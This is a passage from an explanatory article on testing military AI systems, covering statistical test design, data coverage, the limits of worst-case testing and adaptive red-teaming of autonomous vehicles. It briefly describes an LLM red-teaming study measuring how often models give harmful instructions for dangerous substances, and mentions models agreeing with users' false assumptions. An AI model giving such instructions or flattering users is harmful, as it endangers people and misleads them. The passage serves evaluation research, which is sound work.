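The interval widens from 2.6 to 3.7 points because the estimate now depends mostly on the 160 hazy trials. If missions also involve intermediate amounts of haze, testers can draw thousands of conditions from the operational profile, use the fitted model to predict the detection rate in each, and average the predictions.

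Even careful testers can be misled if they don't weight their results by how often each kind of input occurs in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a hypothetical classifier that correctly identifies 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and either tester could have weighted the two accuracies by that ratio to find that the classifier would be 90.7 per cent accurate there.

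A later test of the mine-detecting sonar on a US Navy Virginia-class submarine gave a lower average than the original test, so the sonar seemed to have gotten worse. DOT&E analyzed the results by type of mine and found that the sonar's performance had not changed significantly. The averages differed because the two minefields contained different mixes of mines.

Reweighting has to reflect how conditions occur together. Haze, darkness and clutter may each be common but rarely occur together, or each be rare but usually occur together. Specifying the probability of every combination quickly becomes unmanageable, so Wiesbrock proposes that experts specify how common each condition is and describe the main dependencies as functions. An algorithm then works out a complete probability model, from which testers can draw representative cases. Reweighting cannot supply missing data, so if 10 per cent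 of missions involve a condition in which the team flew no trials, the estimate for those missions is a guess.

### Coverage of training and test data

With a learned model, testers need to examine the training data as well as the test points. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea behind covering arrays to compare data sets. Combinatorial coverage is |D|/|U|, where U is the set of all valid combinations of t factor values and D is the set of those combinations that appear in the data.

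Lanus and Freeman illustrate this in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* with four animals (an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl) and three yes-or-no features: hair, live birth and whether the animal lives in the ocean or the woods. The four animals include 10 of the 12 possible pairs of values, so coverage is 83 per cent. A model that learned only from these four would have no example of, for instance, a hairy animal that lays eggs.

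A related measure is the fraction of combinations in one data set that are missing from another. Researchers tried it on models that recognise aircraft in images of California. A model trained on images from the south did worse in the north, but one trained in the north did not get worse in the south. In their talk *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) reported that the northern images contained 98 per cent of the southern combinations, while the southern images contained 88 per cent of the northern ones. The amount of data doesn't explain the result, since the southern set had 21,151 images and the northern one 10,849, according to SoS-VO's *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*. Still, this is one pair of data sets, and many other things differ between the two halves of California.

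In an earlier paper with the same title as the talk, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) ran a more detailed experiment, training a classifier on upright handwritten digits and testing it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and where it falls on a map of visual similarity that another neural network had learned. They counted an image as uncovered if at least one pair of its factor values never appeared together in the training data.

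| Rotation | Share of images uncovered | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.6% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 3.8% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 16.8% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 21.3% | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 31.5% | 21% | 9% |

Uncovered images were clearly harder for the classifier, so coverage can help testers assemble a difficult test set before they run the model. But coverage explains little of the overall drop in accuracy, from 99 per cent on upright digits to 44 per cent on digits rotated 45 degrees. If every image at 45 degrees had been as easy as the covered ones, the classifier would still have scored only 49 per cent.

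The result also depended on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the similarity map, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared, because two of the remaining factors barely change when a digit rotates. Even with all four factors, only one version of the measure correlated with accuracy. The fraction of training combinations missing from the test images rose steadily from 4 to 28 per cent as accuracy fell. The fraction of test combinations missing from training, which seems the more natural warning sign, varied between 5 and 10 per cent without a clear trend.

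The paper presents its results as a rebuttal of earlier critics, who had found no correlation between a network's errors on ordinary inputs and the coverage of its internal parts. It shows that some correlation can exist when testers measure coverage of the data instead, but not that coverage is a dependable predictor. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, a 2023 paper on the same measures, acknowledges that their usefulness depends on the data set and proposes reducing the problem by first learning a representation that moves different classes further apart.

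Researchers can also run an experiment to find which factors matter. Lanus and Freeman describe a method in which they repeatedly train a model from scratch, leaving out one combination of conditions each time, and compare its performance on test images with and without that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, landscape type, hour of day and image resolution affected both precision (the share of reported aircraft that were real) and recall (the share of real aircraft that the model found). Season affected only recall, and the maximum viewing angle from vertical affected neither. The evidence for landscape was strong, with a p-value of 0.0007 or less on both measures. The evidence for season was weak (p = 0.038), especially since the researchers tested five factors on several measures. In Liu and colleagues' radar experiments, however, viewing angle had a very large effect, so a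 list of factors that works for one sensor and range of conditions may not work for another.

Aviation researchers have begun to combine coverage with the operational profile. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) first checks whether simulated near-collisions are representative and adds data if they aren't. It then checks that the necessary combinations are present, in that order because adding data changes the combinations. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) requires at least one scenario in every combination of bins. The drone's six factors would make 729 combinations with three bins each and a million with ten. To limit the number of combinations, the method first groups the factors and rules out impossible combinations.

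### Factors for language models

A large language model (LLM) has no obvious equivalent of range or haze. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (2025), O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the US Army Evaluation Center, proposes five groups of factors: the users, their tasks, the documents the system draws on, the system's configuration, and the kind of answer required. She assumes a common type of system that looks up answers in a fixed collection of documents.

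Many of her suggestions can be turned directly into planned experiments. Testers can pair prompts that are identical except for a typing error, or ask for the same fact in both directions, because a model that has learned "A is B" may fail to answer a question about B. They can include prompts with a false assumption, since training from human feedback tends to make models agree with the user. They can also ask about something none of the documents mention, where the right response is "I don't know".

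Scoring answers as passes or failures, like the drone's detections, assumes that trials are independent and interchangeable. They aren't independent if earlier prompts remain in the model's memory, and they aren't interchangeable if the test mixes easy and hard questions. O'Brien also prefers expert juries to scoring by another LLM for tasks such as summarising, because the second model makes its own mistakes.

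This proposal draws on published research and does not report trials. Its list of factors is long, and O'Brien's eight prompt factors alone, at two levels each, make 256 combinations. Six prompts would cover every pair of levels but would provide very little information about average performance.

DOE is even harder to apply to LLMs that act as agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and concludes that a sample of tests can represent a system's overall behaviour only if testers can divide up or otherwise bound what the system might do. Agents' behaviour is harder to bound because they choose their own information sources, use tools and retain memories between sessions. If an agent remembers earlier trials, testers who repeat a trial are, in effect, no longer testing the same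 system.

### How an average can still be wrong

The Department of Defense had good reason to hedge its claim that DOE suits average performance, because the margin of 2.6 points covers only random variation between trials. Mistakes in the factors, the profile or the model add further error.

Suppose the drone's testers didn't think of snow and flew all 320 trials over bare ground. If the drone detects 94 per cent of vehicles on bare ground but 60 per cent on snow, and snow covers the ground on a fifth of missions, its real average is 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 60 = 87 per cent. That is well outside the interval, and more trials over bare ground would not bring the estimate closer.

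Defenders of DOE can fairly blame this on bad planning rather than the method. Recording conditions that nobody planned to vary can expose some omissions, and experiments like those on aircraft images can identify others, but neither helps with a condition that is missing from all the available data. The operational profile has a similar problem. Testers can recalculate the average in minutes when the profile changes, but only if they know it has changed, and the profile for a future war is partly guesswork.

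A fitted model that is too smooth causes a different kind of error. The half-fraction tests every factor only at 0 or 1, so it provides no direct evidence about performance in between. If the detection rate changes linearly between each factor's extremes, the average over the corners equals the average over the whole range, assuming that all conditions are equally likely and that the six factors don't all interact. But suppose that the drone uses one camera by day and another by night, and neither works well at dusk. Detection is 94 per cent at both extremes of darkness and falls along a parabola to 80 per cent halfway between them. The true average is about 85 per cent, but the average over the corners is still 94 per cent.

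This problem is the easiest to fix. Testers can add centre points, with every factor at 0.5, where the drone would score about 80 per cent and a few dozen trials would probably reveal the dip. They can go further with a space-filling design. *Robust designs for Gaussian process emulation of computer experiments* (Mak and Joseph, 2025) studies sets of points meant both to estimate an average accurately and to reproduce the whole surface, and reports good results on smooth and fairly rugged surfaces. The guarantee for the average requires some smoothness. With six factors, the surface's derivatives up to the fourth order must exist and have finite mean squares. A sudden drop in performance violates that condition, but a narrow drop would barely affect the average, so the test points could miss it entirely and still estimate the average accurately.

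Testers who don't trust any assumption that performance varies smoothly across conditions can draw their test conditions at random from the operational profile, which is essentially what Wiesbrock recommends. With 320 independent draws and a 94 per cent detection rate, the margin of error is again about 2.6 percentage points, however abruptly the model's performance changes between conditions. Random draws give less information about individual factors, particularly rare settings, which may appear only a few times.

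## Why can the same test points not reveal the worst case?

Each condition contributes to average performance in proportion to how often it occurs, so testers can estimate the average from a random sample. The worst case may occur only in one small region of conditions. Results from test points outside that region are evidence about it only if performance in the region is related to performance at those points, and testers often have no reason to assume this for a learned model.

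### Why extra factors do not make an average harder to estimate

Suppose testers draw n conditions at random from the operational profile and run one trial in each. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single result. Variances of independent results add, so the sum of the results has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard error of the average, which is its typical distance from the true value, is therefore

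σ/√n.

The margin of error doesn't depend on the number of factors, so the drone's 2.6 percentage points from 320 random trials would be the same with sixty factors as with six. Abrupt failures can't push the margin above 5.5 points, because σ is never more than 0.5 for a yes-or-no result. *The Quantum Setting with Randomized Queries for Continuous Problems* gives the more general result that, for any function whose mean square is at most 1, about 1/ε² random points reduce the typical error of the estimated average to ε in any number of dimensions.

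Choosing points at random can reduce the number needed to estimate an average. *Optimal Algorithms for Numerical Integration* (Novak, 2023) reviews results on averaging functions of d factors with bounded derivatives up to order k. With the best fixed set of n points, the guaranteed error shrinks as n^(−k/d). Random choice improves this to n^(−k/d − 1/2). For six factors and k = 1, halving the error takes 64 times as many fixed points, but only about three times as many if the method uses randomness.

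Randomness helps much less when predictions must be accurate at every point instead of on average. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) cites a proof by Kunsch that the number of measurements needed can then grow exponentially with the number of factors, even if the function is infinitely smooth and the method chooses each measurement based on earlier ones.

### A failure region that the drone's test would miss

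Suppose the drone never detects a vehicle when all six factors are between 0.55 and 0.85, and detects 94 per cent of vehicles in all other conditions. If all conditions are equally likely, this failure region contains 0.3⁶ = 0.0729 per cent of them. It lowers the average by 0.07 percentage points, which is too small to detect with a margin of error of 2.6 points.

The 32 corner points all fall outside the region, because every factor at a corner is either 0 or 1. Adding the other 32 corners would not help, for the same reason, and neither would adding a centre point, since 0.5 is just outside the region. A random Latin hypercube of 60 points has at most about a 4 per cent chance of placing a point inside it.

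With n random trials, the chance that at least one falls in the region is 1 − (1 − 0.000729)ⁿ. For 320 trials this is 21 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent takes about 4,100 trials, nearly 13 times as many.

Even then, the testers may not realise what they have found. They expect about 19 misses in 320 trials, and one more from the region would look like the others. In 4,100 trials they would see about 250 misses, of which only three or so would come from the region. They would have to notice that those three occurred under similar conditions.

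A grid of test points with three levels per factor, at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, is guaranteed to place at least one point in any box with sides of 0.3, because it leaves no gap that wide. The grid has 3⁶ = 729 points. No other arrangement can guarantee this with fewer, because 729 such boxes fit into the space without touching and each needs its own point. For boxes with sides of 0.1, the minimum rises to 9⁶ = 531,441 points, about 1,660 times as many as in the drone's whole test.

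These numbers are so large because the failure depends on all six factors at once. The table shows what happens if it depends on fewer factors, with the drone failing whenever those factors are all between 0.55 and 0.85.

| Factors the failure depends on | Share of conditions | Drop in average (points) | Chance that 320 random trials hit it | Random trials for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
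| 1 | 30% | 28 | Over 99.9% | 9 |
| 2 | 9% | 8.5 | Over 99.9% | 32 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 2.5 | Over 99.9% | 110 |
| 4 | 0.81% | 0.8 | 93% | 369 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 0.2 | 54% | 1,232 |
| 6 | 0.07% | 0.07 | 21% | 4,108 |

A random sample of ordinary size will therefore usually hit a region this wide if the failure depends on four or fewer factors. The corner points miss it in every row, including the first, where the drone fails in 30 per cent of conditions.

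Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) make a similar distinction in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a report for the Pentagon's developmental test office. They think traditional testing works for functions such as anti-lock brakes, which apply a simple threshold to one sensor. They think it fails for systems that combine many inputs with memory and mission context, because these have too many possible states, and respond too nonlinearly, for design of experiments to guarantee adequate coverage.

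Simulation lets testers cover more points, but still only a limited number. If a simulator and the drone's model could together process 1,000 images a second, they would get through a six-factor grid of 531,441 points in about nine minutes. A twelve-factor grid with the same number of values per factor would have 282 billion points and take about nine years.

### How much a limit on the rate of change would help

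A finite number of test points can bound a maximum if performance can't change too quickly between them. The usual way to express this limit is a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that results at any two points differ by at most K times the distance between them. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (Benning, 2025) explains how to use K to bound the maximum. For a tolerance t, the result at one point is within t of the result at any point up to t/K away. The tester covers the whole space with balls of radius t/K, tests the centre of each, and takes the worst result.

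For the drone, let distance mean the largest difference on any one factor. If testers divide each factor's range into m equal bands and test the middle of each, no condition is further than 1/(2m) from a test point. The error is then at most K/(2m), so they need m = K/(2t) levels per factor and, with d factors,

(K/2t)^d test points.

Suppose K = 1, a gentle slope on which the detection rate could fall from 100 per cent to zero only across the full range of a factor. Testers would then need ten levels of each factor to bound the worst detection rate to within 5 percentage points. That means ten test points for one factor, 1,000 for three and a million for six, assuming that testers can measure the exact detection rate at each one. To estimate the average detection rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, they would need at most 385 random trials, however many factors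 there are.

At the edge of the drone's failure region, detection drops from 94 per cent to zero at once, so no finite K exists. If detection instead fell steadily over a distance of 0.05, K would be about 19 and the grid would need about 44 trillion points.

Choosing points one at a time doesn't change this arithmetic. The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm uses a known K and all the results so far to work out where the maximum could still be, then tests there. According to *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (2020), earlier work showed that no algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee. Yet the guaranteed limit on the gap between the largest value found and the true maximum shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so with six factors, halving that limit takes 64 times as many tests. Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024) proved in *LIPO+* that a related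 family of search algorithms quickly comes to resemble purely random search as the number of dimensions grows.

Testers of a learned model also rarely know K. Some algorithms estimate it from the differences between results at random points, but *Regret analysis* points out that the guarantees for one such method become meaningless if random pairs of points are unlikely to reveal the steepest slope. With the drone, only a pair that includes a point in the failure region could reveal that slope, and 320 random trials will probably not contain such a point.

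These results are about guarantees, and they assume the function that is hardest to search. Benning notes that tests of such a function give no clue where to look, because they all return the same value until one happens to land in the right place. A function chosen at random would seldom be that hard to search, and developers routinely train models with millions of parameters even though the worst-case theory suggests this is hopeless. A search may therefore find failures in a real system with far fewer tests than the formula requires, but with so few tests it can't guarantee that it has found the worst one.

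### Why scatter at the test points does not reveal a jump between them

Testers who repeat trials at each test point can calculate how much the results vary. Design-of-experiments methods use this variation to put a margin of error on predictions between the points, which is partly why the Department of Defense objects to using these methods for worst-case testing.

Two drones could be identical except that only one has the failure region. Both would have the same detection rate at each of the 32 corner points, so the results of the 320 trials would have the same probability distribution for both. No calculation based on those results could show which drone produced them. Flying 32,000 trials at the same corners would give very precise detection rates there but would not help distinguish the drones.

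Mathematicians use the same idea to prove limits on search. One proof in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) compares two functions that differ only inside a small region. An algorithm that has not sampled that region can't tell them apart.

Variation between repeated trials comes from things the team didn't control, such as gusts of wind or the exact position of the vehicle. The distance between the results and a fitted surface shows how well the surface describes the tested points. Either could be useful evidence about the gaps between those points if performance were known to vary in the same way there, but the data don't show whether it does.

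A Gaussian process makes the assumption explicit in a correlation function, which specifies how quickly results become unrelated as conditions move apart. Its estimates of uncertainty at untested points do not by themselves solve the problem, because they depend on this function and on where the test points are. Mak and Joseph note that analysts typically have to specify the function in advance, even when they know little about the surface.

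If a system is tested at 0 and 1 on a single factor, analysts can use the results to predict its performance at the midpoint. With a common bell-shaped correlation function and a length scale of 1, the standard error of that prediction is 17 per cent of the surface's overall standard deviation. With a length scale of 0.2, it is 99.8 per cent, so the tests give almost no information about the midpoint. The two test results could be identical in both cases. Analysts can estimate the length scale from a larger set of results, but if those all come from smooth regions of the surface, the estimate will be too long for rougher regions.

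### What a test without failures shows

Suppose that none of the drone's 320 trials included a serious error, such as reporting a bus full of civilians as a military vehicle. If such errors have probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

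p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 320 clean trials, the limit is 0.93 per cent. A drone that made serious errors at that rate would make about 93 in 10,000 missions. The same calculation works for other confidence levels, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* explains for medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n, or 1.4 per cent for the drone.

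To support a claim that serious errors occur less than once in a million trials, the team would need about three million trials without a serious error. Sparrow and colleagues note that the US military already fields explosives whose chance of catastrophic failure must be below one in a million or one in ten million, and that it is not feasible to test such small probabilities directly. Engineers instead rely on analysis and build an argument from all the evidence they have.

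The bound also applies only if testers draw the trials from the operational profile. Ten failure-free trials at each of 32 corner points support a claim only about those points, not about missions. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that random sampling solves the problem for autonomous systems, because testers probably won't know the right distribution to sample from, even without an adversary.

Software engineers reached this limit long before modern machine learning. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that barely meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies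 they would still expect to wait 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. For one of six programs in an experiment, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar answer with a Bayesian calculation. An observer who starts with no particular opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To give it the same chance of running for a billion more hours, the observer would need to have already seen a billion hours without failure. Strong prior beliefs can justify that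 confidence after less testing, but the confidence then comes mostly from those beliefs rather than the test.

Most military systems don't have to meet a one-in-a-billion standard. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military safety requirements are often lower than those for similar civilian systems, because designers also have to consider the danger from the enemy. Showing that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 missions takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which may be affordable for a cheap drone but not for a missile.

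### Extrapolating from the largest errors

The zero-failure bound uses only whether each trial failed. If testers also measure the size of each error, they may do better with extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of floods rarer than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three families of distributions, whatever the distribution of ordinary values. An analyst can therefore fit a curve to the largest observations and extend it to rarer ones.

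Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested this on language models. They generated up to 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of several dangerous substances and measured p, the probability that a model would respond to a given request with a particular harmful answer. They converted p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), so that for high scores the share S of requests with a score above ψ should roughly follow a straight line:

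log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The line was fitted to the ten highest scores in a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests and extended to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In 72 per cent of cases, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The difference was much larger for predictions of how often p would exceed a threshold that few or no sampled requests had reached. Predictions extrapolated from the top ten scores were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while those based on the bell curve were off by a factor of 2,000 or more. Rare results were therefore very hard to predict from typical ones, but the most extreme results in the sample predicted slightly more extreme ones fairly well.

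*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports that 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 queries could be used to make reliable forecasts for the other 70 per cent. This is a less demanding test, because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first.

Extrapolation can work if large errors are more severe versions of the moderate ones in the sample. It fails if they have a separate cause that the sample doesn't contain. Suppose the drone also estimates each vehicle's position, and outside the failure region its errors have an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 metres. The largest error in 320 trials would be about 13 metres on average, and an analyst who extended the curve correctly would predict a largest error of about 29 metres in a million flights. But suppose in the failure region the model locks on to the wrong object and its estimate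 is off by 500 metres. This would happen on about 729 of the million flights, and there is a 79 per cent chance that none of the 320 trials would include one.

More careful curve fitting would not help, because the errors outside the region are unaffected by the second mechanism. If one trial did land in the region, a 500-metre error would be an obvious reason to investigate, since the previous maximum was 13 metres. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a sample may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the sample and that users don't adapt their requests to the model, but an enemy would try to adapt them.

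### What is old about this problem, and what learned models add

These problems apply to software in general, not only to machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that digital systems have discontinuous responses, so "continuity assumptions cannot be used in validating software". They also wrote that software fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress is too high. A bridge that survives twice its normal load will probably survive the normal load, but a program often has no equivalent of a double load. The case against interpolating between test points is therefore more than 30 years old, as is the argument that failure-free testing provides only limited evidence.

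The Department of Defense guidebook treats hand-programmed AI as ordinary software, to which standard software tests apply. It says that ML models can be more sensitive to small changes than traditional software and can have more extreme worst cases, but it gives no figures for the difference. The better argument for treating ML models separately is that their testers lack several of the things software testers use to cope with discontinuity.

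Testers can read conventional code to find where a system's behaviour changes. If a programmer has written a rule that switches cameras when darkness exceeds 0.55, a tester can find that line and try 0.54 and 0.56. A neural network may behave just as abruptly at 0.55 without containing any such line. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that the internals of large models are too hard to understand for engineers to find errors or gaps in coverage by inspection. Developers of conventional safety-critical software can also check each part against a specification, whereas a learned model's behaviour comes from examples.

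Learned models also often receive far more data than the factors describe. The drone's image may have a million pixels, and countless different images share the same six factor values. Even testing all 531,441 points in the grid would use only one or a few images per combination. The National Academies note that every image is quite far from every other in raw pixels, which makes it hard to define what it means for a data set to cover the possibilities. If the model is brittle, a result for one image may not hold even for a nearly identical one.

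Routine errors make rare failures harder to notice. An error rate of 5 per cent on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, counts as excellent, while standards for the most critical conventional software call for failure rates below one in a billion. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher quoted in the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, attributes part of this gap to his field having generally concentrated on average accuracy, while safety engineers have concentrated on the worst case. Engineers look for a bug when a flight-control program gives a wrong answer, but when the drone misses a vehicle, its testers have 18 other misses to compare it with and little reason to think this one is unusual.

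Repairs to neural networks are also less predictable. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even in conventional software a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to be confident it hasn't is a long run without a failure. A programmer can often confine a fix to a few lines, but retraining a network to remove one failure region may change its behaviour anywhere else. Failure-free trials of the old version are therefore weak evidence about the new one.

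## How does sequential red-teaming find failures between test points?

Random testing needs about 4,100 trials for a 95 per cent chance of hitting the drone's failure region. Testers who use each result to choose the next trial could find the same region in about 112 simulated trials if performance starts to decline before it collapses. Without that early decline, this method is no better than random testing.

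### The search loop

In its automated form, sequential red-teaming is a loop:

1. Define a severity score, s(x), that is higher the worse the system does in condition x.
2. Run an initial set of cases spread across the range of conditions.
3. Fit a surrogate model to all the results so far. For any untested condition, it gives a predicted severity, μ(x), and an uncertainty, σ(x).
4. Pick the condition with the highest value of μ(x) + κσ(x), where κ is a number that the testers choose.
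5. Run that case and add the result to the data.
6. Return to step 3 until the budget is spent, then report every failure.

The rule in step 4 balances predicted severity against uncertainty. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 1. Condition A is close to an earlier bad result and has a predicted severity of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.05. Condition B is in an unexplored area, with a predicted severity of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.25. If κ is 1, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.55, so the testers run A. If κ is 2, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.80, so they run B.

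The surrogate is often a Gaussian process, as in design of experiments, but in red-teaming testers run every case it suggests instead of reporting its predictions. A bad prediction can waste a trial or cause testers to miss a real failure, but it can't lead them to report a failure that didn't happen.

The Department of Defense notes that several tools already automate this kind of testing, all designed for programmes that have an accredited simulation. Live testing is rarely suitable for sequential red-teaming, which may need thousands of trials in an order that nobody can schedule in advance.

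### Following a slope

Suppose the drone's test team can simulate camera images for any combination of the six factors. The team knows exactly where it placed each vehicle, so it can check the model's outline of that vehicle. The severity score is the share of the vehicle that the outline misses, so a score of 1 means the model missed the vehicle entirely.

As before, the drone never detects a vehicle when all six factors are between 0.55 and 0.85. Now suppose that its outlines also get worse in a wider zone, where all six factors are between 0.38 and 0.98, and keep getting worse as each factor approaches the failure region. This zone contains 0.6⁶ = 4.7 per cent of all conditions. If the team starts with 100 random cases, the chance that at least one lands in the zone is 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent.

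From there, even a simple search without a surrogate is enough. The team tries raising one factor by 0.2 and lowering it by 0.2, keeps whichever change increases the severity score (if either does), and moves on to the next factor. From anywhere in the zone, a step of 0.2 in the right direction brings a factor to between 0.55 and 0.85. The six factors take at most 12 trials, for a total of 112. The same number of random trials would have about an 8 per cent chance of hitting the failure region.

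The example assumes that the team can measure the score exactly, but in practice it would have to average over several images in each condition. The example also depends on a good choice of score. Outside the failure region, the model still detects 94 per cent of vehicles, even in the zone where its outlines are poor. A team that recorded only detections and misses would therefore see no gradual decline to guide it towards the failure region.

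### When adapting helps

Without the wider zone, the model works normally right up to the edge of the failure region. Trials outside the region give no clue where it is, so the team could have chosen its whole sequence of cases in advance. Adapting therefore can't improve on the grid of 729 points.

The mathematician Nikolai Bakhvalov proved more generally that for many problems, including estimating an average, choosing test points adaptively gives no better worst-case guarantee than fixing them all in advance. The theorem applies if the set of possible performance surfaces is symmetric and convex, meaning that turning a possible surface upside down, or averaging any two, always produces another possible surface.

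Adapting can help a lot when that condition fails. Suppose the team holds five factors at 0.7 and knows that the drone works at a haze of 0.5, fails at 0.7 and switches exactly once in between. If the team always tests the middle of the remaining interval, ten trials will locate the switch to within 0.0002. It would take 1,023 evenly spaced trials, fixed in advance, to reach the same precision. Bakhvalov's theorem doesn't apply here because the average of two surfaces that each switch once, at different places, has two steps.

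Once testers have found a failure region, they can map its edges with relatively few tests. Finding the region is harder, because testers depend on some gradual change in the results to lead them toward it.

### Boundary search

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help military test ranges choose their few live tests of autonomous vehicles. RAPT searches for performance boundaries instead of the worst result (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017, *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*). At a performance boundary, a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the outcome. For example, moving an obstacle slightly might turn a successful mission into a failed one.

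The loop is the same except for the rule that selects the next case. RAPT fits a Gaussian process to the results and picks the cases with the highest value of

(slope)^g × (uncertainty)^v,

where the slope is how steeply predicted performance changes at that point, and g and v are settings that shift the balance between the two terms. Multiplying the terms gives a low value to flat areas, and also to steep areas that the search has already covered thoroughly.

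After the search, RAPT sorts the results into performance modes, such as completing the mission but breaking a safety rule. It then pairs similar scenarios that ended in different modes. Engineers can compare the scenarios in each pair to work out what changed the outcome.

Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, describes one such pair from simulations of an undersea vehicle. In one run, the vehicle obeyed every safety rule but did not finish its mission. In the other, it had a shorter window to surface and transmit data, so it gave up sooner on getting around a barrier and had enough fuel left to complete the mission. But it then got stuck between the barriers and a no-go area, and when its fuel ran low it crossed the no-go area to get home. Few testers would have guessed that a transmission schedule could determine whether the vehicle entered a no-go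 area.

Gaussian processes become slow as results accumulate, so Mullins also developed a simpler rule based on each candidate's nearest tested neighbours. It favours candidates whose neighbours are far away and had results that differed from one another. Mullins compared this rule with a space-filling design on artificial functions with exactly known boundaries. The table shows how many runs each method needed to find most of the boundaries.

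| Number of factors | Space-filling design | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,100 | 500 |
| 3 | 26,200 | 12,100 |

The adaptive search needed less than half as many runs in both cases. But with a third factor, both methods needed about 24 times as many runs, so adapting reduced the number of runs without slowing its growth. The counts are only a rough guide, because they are inconsistent with the coverage percentages that Mullins reports alongside them.

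An existing adaptive method, designed to make a surrogate accurate everywhere, needed 960 runs with two factors, not many fewer than the space-filling design. Testers therefore have to match the rule for picking cases to their aim, because a rule that is good for modelling the whole surface may be poor at finding sharp drops in performance.

Irrelevant factors also weaken the adaptive search, so adding every conceivable factor to be on the safe side can make testing less effective. Mullins added up to ten factors that had no effect on the outcome and gave each method 10,000 runs. The share of the adaptive search's runs that fell close to a boundary dropped by about 90 per cent, making the search little better than the space-filling design. For a modified version, which estimates how much each factor matters and compresses the range of those that matter little, the share dropped by only about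 15 per cent.

The largest comparison used the undersea vehicle and 18 factors, including the start time (which set the tidal current), the positions of obstacles and the order of tasks. Mullins submitted a million simulated missions for each method, in batches of 10,000. On average, the modified adaptive search tested cases about 10 per cent closer to a boundary than the space-filling design did. Its cases were also spread more evenly across the types of boundary. The share on the most common type fell by 20 per cent, while the shares on the rarer types rose by at least half.

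These gains are useful but modest for a million runs. Mullins also deliberately gave the vehicle poor decision-making so that every kind of outcome would occur fairly often. A well-designed vehicle would fail less often, so its failures could be harder to find.

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems, published in September 2025, lists RAPT and two similar tools. It recommends using boundary search to decide where to focus live testing, provided the simulation is representative enough. The guidebook gives no figures on how well the tools perform.

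### Adaptive stress testing

Many failures result from a sequence of events, not a single combination of conditions. Whether two aircraft nearly collide may depend on sensor errors and on what both pilots do from one second to the next. Even if each second brings one of ten possible disturbances, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences in 50 seconds.

Most sequences that end in failure aren't worth knowing about. An oncoming car can always swerve into your lane too late for any self-driving system to avoid the crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

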